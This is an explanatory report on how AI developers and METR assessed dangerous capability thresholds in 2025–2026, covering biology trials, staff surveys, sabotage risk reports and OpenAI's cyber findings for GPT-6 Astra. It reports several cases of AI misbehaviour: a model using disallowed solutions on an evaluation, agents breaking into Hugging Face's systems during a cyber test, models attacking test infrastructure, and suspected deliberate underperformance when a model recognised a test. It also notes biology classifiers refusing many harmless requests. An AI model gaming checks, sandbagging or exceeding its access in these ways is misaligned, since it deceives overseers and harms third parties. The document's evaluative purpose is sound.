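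In the original count, 56 of the 77 people with models requested the right pieces and 12 of those succeeded, a rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people actually used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had chosen correctly, and only 29 of those had also used a workable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%. This higher rate may overstate the novices' skill at the bench, since people who got the analysis right may also have been more careful there. Even so, at least 27 people who had seemed to fail at the bench had failed at a step that required no manual skill, often after the models had given them wrong advice.

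The gap between the tests and the trial therefore seems to have two parts. One is physical skill, which is hard to teach through a text conversation. The other is the difference between answering an expert's well-formed question and guiding a beginner who does not know what to ask and cannot recognise a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The second part matters more for a developer's decisions, because better models could close that part of the gap even if users' lab skills did not improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes identified in their study and cope much better with poor prompts.

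### The missing successor

No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026. In a publication that month, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice of older and newer models but did not put new participants in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also published that month, introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, because tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. These tasks should test models more realistically, but they do not measure what a novice can do with a model.

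METR's post proposes large trials about twice a year, which developers could pay for jointly, with quicker tests of each model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Staffing was a harder problem than money, since the project took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial has worrying results, which is impossible once the model's weights are public. It covers only novices. A trial of whether models help experts design something new, which is closer to what ASL-4 was about, would need participants who are much harder to recruit and a definition of success that nobody has worked out yet.

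A repeat would also have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial needs roughly 250 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Active Site had. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If they are right, no trial of a practical size could distinguish that result from no effect.

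## November 2025 to spring 2026: ruling out automated AI research by staff survey

After May 2025, Anthropic no longer tried to rule out ASL-3 for its strongest models, but it still had to show that they had not reached the next two thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research. It had judged Claude Opus 4 to be far from the biological weapons threshold, and the model had scored below the limit on the main tests for automated AI research. Most of that margin was gone by November 2025, when Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling out the two thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

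To reach Anthropic's AI-research threshold, a model must be able to replace the company's junior researchers. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI progress until current ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer work. It also treats this ability as an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limits for a straightforward rule-out. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the model had reached them only narrowly, and it surveyed its own staff for further evidence. None of the 18 employees surveyed, who were among the heaviest users of the model for programming, thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic expected the model to have trouble working coherently for weeks without supervision and collaborating as a junior researcher would,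 weaknesses that have little to do with technical skill.

Anthropic expected this pattern to continue. It predicted that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can, while still struggling with much longer projects that involve other people. If so, harder versions of the same tasks would saturate too, and a test of what models still could not do would have to last for weeks. Anthropic said it might build such tests, but its evaluations might also have to rely more on expert judgment.

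### The tasks that Opus 4.6 saturated

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic tested it on two suites of research tasks and a set of hard programming problems. The company ran each task many times and usually reported the best result.

| Task | Limit | Human time the limit represents | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code faster ("kernels") | 100× | Between 1 and 8 hours | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold |
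| Forecasting, medium version (lower is better) | 5.8 | 8 hours | 5.76 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | Not given | 5.86 |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 4–8 hours | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 4 hours | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 40 hours | 65.83% |
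| Second research suite, weighted average | 0.6 | Not given | 0.6124 |
| Hard programming problems | 22.5 of 45 | More than 1 hour each | 21.24 |

On the kernels task, Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200× improvement and about 40 hours to reach 300×. By that estimate, the model's best result with the standard scaffold would have taken an expert slightly less than a day, while its result with the experimental scaffold would have taken more than a week. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were holding the model back. A low score may therefore reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

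Anthropic found that, in two parts of a kernels evaluation, the model consistently used solutions that the instructions had explicitly disallowed. Anthropic did not say whether any of these solutions contributed to the 427× result.

The model still scored low on a few tests. Anthropic named forecasting as the exception in the first suite, but the model also fell well short on the complex compiler tests, which are among the tasks that take humans longest, and narrowly missed the limit on the hard programming problems. A failure at this earlier milestone could have ruled out the AI-research threshold, but Anthropic did not use the result this way. It had already met the policy's requirements for models at that milestone, and a shortfall of about one problem in 45 would have been weak grounds for ruling out the threshold when the model was beating eight-hour limits on other tests.

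Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, which no longer helped to rule out the threshold, and that it would probably stop using them. The model had also saturated its cyberattack tests, for which the policy set no formal threshold. These results did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, because each task comes with a clear goal and a score, while a junior researcher spends weeks on problems that have neither. But Anthropic called its rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it could not tell how much margin was left.

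### Sixteen employees

The decision now depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. They included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, whereas the previous survey had concentrated on heavy users. Anthropic explained in a footnote that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who have hardly used a model know less about what it can do. The broader sample suits a question about a typical researcher's job but makes the two surveys hard to compare.

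The main question was whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in the respondent's own area. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five people in those groups and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

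Anthropic had good reason to check those answers, but it contacted only the people whose answers suggested danger, so its follow-up could lower the count of such answers but not raise it. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question and erred in the other direction.

The company had also set no limit for the survey in advance. It said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. It had been more specific with Opus 4, when the rule-out required positive answers from fewer than half of the respondents and a median productivity estimate below 3×. Under that criterion, Anthropic could have published people's first answers and still cleared Opus 4.6, since 5 of 16 respondents (31%) answered positively and the median productivity gain was 100%, or 2×.

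In their comments, several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and said that, with some guidance, it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in under a day. They also found that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lacked the taste to find simple solutions. Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. Separately, Anthropic reviewed how its staff used the model in their daily work and found a significant number of research tasks that the model had failed to complete but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

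### What fifteen answers can bound

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the main question. METR (2026) learned this while reviewing the company's argument and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. The accurate result is therefore that 15 people answered directly and none said yes.

The following calculation treats those 15 people as a random sample of similar staff. If a share p of such staff would say yes, the probability that 15 in a row say no is (1 − p)^15. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

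(1 − p)^15 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

So up to about 18% of similar employees might say yes, or up to about 26% if the person who never answered is counted as a yes.

Both figures are bounds on staff opinion, not on what the model can do. If nobody at the company had yet seen what the model could do with a better scaffold, surveying 1,000 people would push the bound below 1% but provide no evidence about the effect of that scaffold.

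### METR's review

Anthropic repeated the survey result in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the policy it had rewritten that month. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold "as defined", and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR spent about two months reviewing that part of the argument. It wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing answer. METR recommends the first review to readers.

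The survey's answer options were a serious problem. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. In the earlier example with invented costs, a safeguard was worth activating once the probability of danger passed 1.25%. If fifteen people choose "below 50%", we can't tell whether their estimates were above or below 1.25%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

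The survey's wording also favoured a rule-out. Its title named ASL-4, and its first line described the survey to employees as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, along with the small sample and the possibility that employees felt pressure in the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it had seen only summaries. METR was more concerned about whether staff could judge such things. After its own trials of AI's effect on programmers, it was sceptical that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their work, especially when they had to estimate the most that anyone could get out of a model they had barely used.

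The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result. Without that qualifier, readers would think employees had ruled out more than they had. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word.

METR also objected to the argument itself, and a better survey would not have resolved that objection. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. If AI did nine-tenths of the work in negligible time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast without any researcher being fully replaced, provided nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down.

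In the same *Risk Report*, Anthropic defines the dangerous capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The survey addressed only full automation. To assess acceleration, the company tracked how quickly its models were improving and estimated that progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

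METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic had extended its conclusion from AI research to research in any field, assuming that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had offered no evidence for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in different sciences.

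METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how Anthropic staff used it, which METR found meaningful but insufficient. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the published evidence.

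That assessment favours the model but is critical of the method. Months of uneventful public use can reassure people about a released model, but a developer does not have that evidence when deciding whether to release one. This evidence is also weaker for automated AI research than for most dangers, because an AI company would probably be the first to automate its own research and might not announce it. METR's separate tests have neither weakness, and a developer could arrange similar ones before a release.

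METR was not fully independent either. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review, a power METR hopes to limit in future. But Anthropic requested no redactions, and a company trying to suppress criticism would probably not have let this review be published.

### Biology at the fourth level

The biological threshold was even harder to assess. A model crosses it if it can raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic could not easily find out what such programmes lack, partly because much of the relevant information is restricted. It concluded that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but wrote each time that the rule-out was less clear than it would like.

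For Opus 4, the company had relied heavily on six computational biology tasks, four of which the model clearly failed. Opus 4.6 passed the lower threshold on all six. It also beat the human expert baseline on a separate set of computational biology problems and scored 0.603 on the creative biology questions; biologists with doctorates had averaged 14% on a subset of those questions. The remaining evidence was mostly specialists' judgment and the results of trials with people.

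In the most relevant trial, experts with doctorates wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than its predecessor:

| Model the experts used | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

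The more time users had, the higher the scores and the fewer the failures. Opus 4.6's users had a day less than Opus 4.5's, so the trial gives little reason to think that Opus 4.6 was the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that the difference in conditions might explain some of the gap.

The absolute number of failures is more useful than the comparison. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal of growing capability. For Opus 4.6 it consulted experts and lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulties of carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. An average of 6.6 is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect this decision. It could affect a later one, because an average of three failures would have been a warning under the old threshold but would count towards a rule-out under the new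 one.

A second trial asked 20 biologists with doctorates for novel ideas. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. But the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, and Anthropic had decided in advance that it would need to see some full successes. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model similarly found it very good at summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling good ideas from bad ones. These results are decent evidence that the model could not yet lead an expert to a new weapon. They are weaker evidence about a state programme with its own experts, who could pick out the good ideas themselves.

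In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". That was the highest of its four risk ratings. METR did not review this part of the report.

### A safety report as the precaution

Anthropic did not rely solely on the survey to comply with its policy on automated AI research. Once a model crossed the AI-research threshold, the policy required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a report on sabotage risk. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a report for every future model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. Doing both would keep the company in compliance whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic compared this approach to its handling of Opus 4 and biological weapons in May 2025.

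Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic had written a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR reviewed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Opus 4.5 received only a preliminary behavioural audit, from which Anthropic inferred that it could make at least as strong a case for that model as for the earlier two.

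Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argues that the company's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. It says that tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also argues that the model is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

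The last two claims are inability arguments. Half of the report's main claims are therefore about what the model cannot do, although Anthropic wrote the report to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what its models can do. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR identified the same survey of 16 employees as the main evidence for the limits on the model's autonomy, and did not think the survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities as they emerged. If the staff had misjudged the model, both the rule-out and part of the precaution would have been wrong for the same reason.

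METR disagreed most about the tests for dangerous goals, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It agreed with the second and fourth claims, mostly agreed with the first and was uncertain about the third. It still accepted the overall conclusion, though it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised the report in early March in response to METR's comments, METR dropped two of its significant objections and six minor ones.

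Unlike the 2025 classifiers, which block dangerous answers whether or not anyone has analysed the risk correctly, a report prevents harm only if writing or reviewing it leads the company to find and fix a problem. But a report takes little effort and does not inconvenience ordinary users, so even a small chance of finding a problem could justify it. It also made Anthropic put its reasoning in a form that outsiders could criticise.

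In biology, Anthropic had no comparable step ready. The summary of its *Risk Report* listed continued monitoring of capabilities as the current measure against novel weapons and mentioned classifiers as a possibility for later. The classifiers already activated under ASL-3 presumably made Opus 4.6 less useful to a state programme too, but Anthropic had designed those safeguards around less capable attackers. It therefore took extra precautions where they were easy to add and otherwise relied on a doubtful rule-out. A developer weighing the effort involved would often do the same, but the policy in force when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 had put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, however demanding the safeguards.

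### The case for asking the staff

There is a good case for using expert judgment here, because Anthropic's threshold describes a job at Anthropic, and the people who do that job and supervise juniors know what it involves better than any test designer. Anthropic argued that measuring a model's real effect on research inside the company could be more efficient and ultimately more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. The old tests also depended on judgment. The designer of the second research suite chose its limit of 0.6, and somebody had to decide how much each task counted towards the average. Readers cannot see those choices in a score of 0.6124, which is partly why it looks more objective than an employee's opinion.

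It also takes little evidence to refute a claim that a model can *fully* automate a job. An experienced researcher can do so by finding routine parts of the work that the model keeps getting wrong, without estimating its general ability. Anthropic's staff had found many such failures. A published list of them, with enough detail for outsiders to judge whether a better scaffold would fix them, would have been stronger evidence than the vote. METR saw some of these examples privately, and they moved it towards Anthropic's conclusion.

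Still, judgment cannot fully replace testing. Employees have an interest in their company's releases, and they can only guess what a model could do with tools that nobody has built yet. METR also disagreed that tests had run out. It thought evaluators could still build tests that put an upper bound on what current models can do, and it urged Anthropic to develop something more rigorous than a survey of 16 people. Such tests would probably have to be long and expensive, but the compiler task suggests that Opus 4.6 could still fail at least some long tasks.

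The survey would have been more useful if Anthropic had treated it as a forecast. Once tests saturate, a decision depends mostly on what the developer already believed, and a survey is a reasonable way to record those beliefs. Employees predicted what the model could do within three months. METR published its review about three months after the launch, having seen no credible sign that anyone had automated a researcher's job. That outcome is almost as consistent with a forecast of 40% as with one of 1%. If Anthropic had asked for percentages, it could have compared them with outcomes across several models and learned how far to trust its staff's predictions about the next one.

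## 2026: what became of the provisional decisions

By early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running safeguards on models that neither company had found to be dangerous. OpenAI settled one such doubt by testing its model GPT-6 Astra. In less than four weeks, it went from suspecting that the model could carry out advanced cyberattacks to concluding that it could. Anthropic rewrote the policy that had made it important to know whether Claude Opus 4 needed biology safeguards, apparently without settling that question. It kept the safeguards and extended them even to its smallest current model.

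### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The cyber tests saturated later than the biology tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, when Anthropic gave it 30 attempts at each. It also solved 66% of CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating. Five months later, OpenAI was still "treating" its newest models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

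OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical, the level above High, by two alternative conditions. A model qualifies if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments.

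OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) and could trigger a security response. These measures were more urgent because in July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence about Astra as preliminary.

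By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, and it summarised that evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Researchers had disclosed these flaws between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cut-off of 30 April. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

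Specialists then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

Biology testers have never had rule-in evidence this direct. The Active Site trial had to use harmless stand-ins for a virus. A working exploit for an unknown flaw is the dangerous thing itself, and OpenAI could watch Astra build one in a controlled test and then report the flaw to the software's makers. Righetti's objection that sceptics can always point to a missing step between the test and the attack is much weaker against the Astra result.

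The published results fall a little short of OpenAI's definition, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems and at all levels of severity. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, in assessments led by experts. It may have more results than it published, and a model that can break into those two can probably break into others. But OpenAI still had to decide how many systems count as "many", and it chose the cautious interpretation.

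### What the finding restricted

OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. The public version helps with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a sample exploit. OpenAI first gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the requests that the model does not refuse.

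OpenAI also tested whether its models would launch attacks that no user had asked for. It gave them the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is weaker evidence than the exploits are, because it is meant to show that a behaviour is absent, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation six days after the launch, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

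By November OpenAI had two more models at Critical, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Sol is the everyday model and costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. An ability that OpenAI first found in its most advanced model was available in a cheaper one within three months.

Outside testers disagreed about how much the new Astra had improved. The UK AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier for cyberattacks, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over the September model. Neither result could affect the rating, because Critical is OpenAI's highest level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the scale may need another level. Without one, the framework provides no way to tell in advance when safeguards adequate for the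 first Critical model will become inadequate.

Anthropic has made no equivalent finding about its own models. Its upper cyber tier describes a model that can run operations entirely on its own, develop new means of attack and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not reach this tier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the model also solved 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, not all of which are solvable, and nearly saturated ExploitBench.

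Both companies could be right, since a model might write excellent exploits and still be unable to run a long operation against defenders who respond. But Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and readers can't tell from the published scores.

### Opus 4's safeguards become the default

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that further testing could return the model to ASL-2. Anthropic does not seem to have since published test results that justified that return or showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The question soon lost its practical importance because stronger models with the same kind of protection replaced Opus 4.

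Anthropic's threshold for significant help to novices is now CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In the model summaries on its website, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and gave Sonnet and Haiku the same automated filters as the earlier Opus 5. As with Opus 4, this wording leaves open the possibility that the models have not reached the threshold, although they are more than a year newer than Opus 4.

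The tests have a different role, however. In 2025 Anthropic made an effort to show that Sonnet 4 did not need the safeguards. For Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests, without experts or participants, because the model was not at the frontier. Haiku scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5, and Anthropic applied the safeguards without having to decide whether a small model could really guide a novice through making a weapon. That makes sense once the classifiers exist, since adding them to another model is much cheaper than running an uplift trial large enough to show that the model doesn't need them.

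Anthropic has been less tentative about Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model. It offers that model to vetted organisations as Mythos 5, with looser restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes the company's assessment that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. This is close to a finding, although "could" doesn't specify how likely that uplift is.

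There is also some evidence that people have tried to misuse the models. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that in September Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. The blocks suggest that there is concerning activity for the monitoring to detect, but they don't show that the users intended to build a weapon or that the models would have helped them succeed.

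The precaution kept Fable 5 from answering some biology questions that Anthropic later concluded it could answer safely, including some about symptoms and laboratory results. Fable 5 launched with broad biology classifiers, which diverted flagged requests to a weaker model. In August, after several weeks of rewriting the rules, Anthropic narrowed the classifiers, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in testing. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5. With Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by about another 40% compared with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

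These figures support one argument for early activation, that a developer needs time in real use to reduce mistaken refusals. They also suggest that the first version of a precaution can be far broader than necessary. An 85% cut is large enough to affect whether the original safeguard was justified, and Anthropic had no way to measure the excess breadth before ordinary users ran into it.

### How Anthropic rules out CB-2

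Anthropic still tries to show that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. It concludes that its smaller models do not reach CB-2 because stronger models don't. It estimates that Sonnet 5.5's relevant abilities are similar to or below those of Opus 5 and well below those of Opus 5.5, and it places Haiku 5.5 below Opus 5.

The comparisons hold on average but not for every skill. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences. The argument also depends on the earlier clearance being sound, as it did for Sonnet 4 in 2025.

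For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic relied on a trial with people. Teams had up to 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each scenario. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 eight-hour days, 7.5 times as long as the teams had. Their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only in September, was 8.4 days.

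The results that counted against CB-2 were about quality. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

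This is reasonable evidence that the model can't supply a new weapon by itself. It is weaker evidence that the model can't help a team that already has good judgment and mainly lacks time, because the time saved nearly doubled between two models while feasibility stayed low. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear how high the numbers would have to go. He also doubts this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

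Anthropic's safeguards suggest that it has doubts of its own. Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, yet the company gave it broader protections than Opus 5, including limits on dual-use biology research. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 did not get them. In practice, this creates a level of protection between CB-1 and CB-2. The reasoning is the same as in May 2025, but applied to the next threshold up, which Anthropic this time says has not been crossed.

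OpenAI faces a similar problem with the Critical threshold in biology. Its wording about the High threshold has become firmer. In 2025 it did not claim to have found ChatGPT agent dangerous, but in November 2026 it "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold. The firmer wording did not come with higher scores on the High-level tests, where the new Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor. It did only a little better on the Critical ones.

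The outside evidence conflicts. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reports that Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than the September model, which could already underperform undetected when testers told it to. But nobody has shown that Astra did so in these tests, and the evaluators may have measured different skills. OpenAI has begun to prepare for Critical anyway, by developing four detailed scenarios to guide its safeguards.

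### A policy without the old pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic changed what it had committed to do about such doubts. The first version of its RSP required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge.

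Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its safety work. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. The ASL-3 protections remain, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop development if a safeguard is missing.

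Its main reason was competition. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company had always kept the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although readers could easily have missed this.

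The argument gives some reason for one company not to pause for long. But competitors were already a concern in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when rivals do not match it protects least when competition is most intense. The same argument also supports weakening almost any burdensome safeguard.

Saturated tests would have put pressure on the old pledge even without competitors. The 2025 policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so once the tests for a threshold saturated, a shortage of safeguards could have forced a halt whether or not the model was dangerous. A halt is usually much harder to justify than a safeguard that takes few resources, and a rule that applies the same standard to both will either cause too many halts or come under pressure to change. Critics can reply that the prospect of a forced halt gave Anthropic a strong reason to prepare safeguards and tests in time, and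 that the rewrite removed that reason.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards the new document as a plan that rests on trust, because the company can change it at any time. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed if the company does not meet the standards it recommends to the industry even while it leads. Another critic, aysja, sees a similar warning in Anthropic's apparent lack of trust in its own measurements of the capabilities that might trigger a pause.

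The record since February partly supports both sides. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, after only three revisions in its first 20 months, which confirms the point about how easily it can change. But the company has also used the new documents to report bad news. In August it raised its estimate of the risk that its models might act in unintended and catastrophic ways from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity testing.

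Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company also met one of its roadmap goals on 6 October, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but the goal is specific enough for outsiders to ask for the evidence.

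### Measuring the pace of research

The rewritten policy also replaced the AI-research threshold that Anthropic's staff survey had tried to rule out. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, rather than just an entry-level researcher. The company can also meet the threshold without such a model if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

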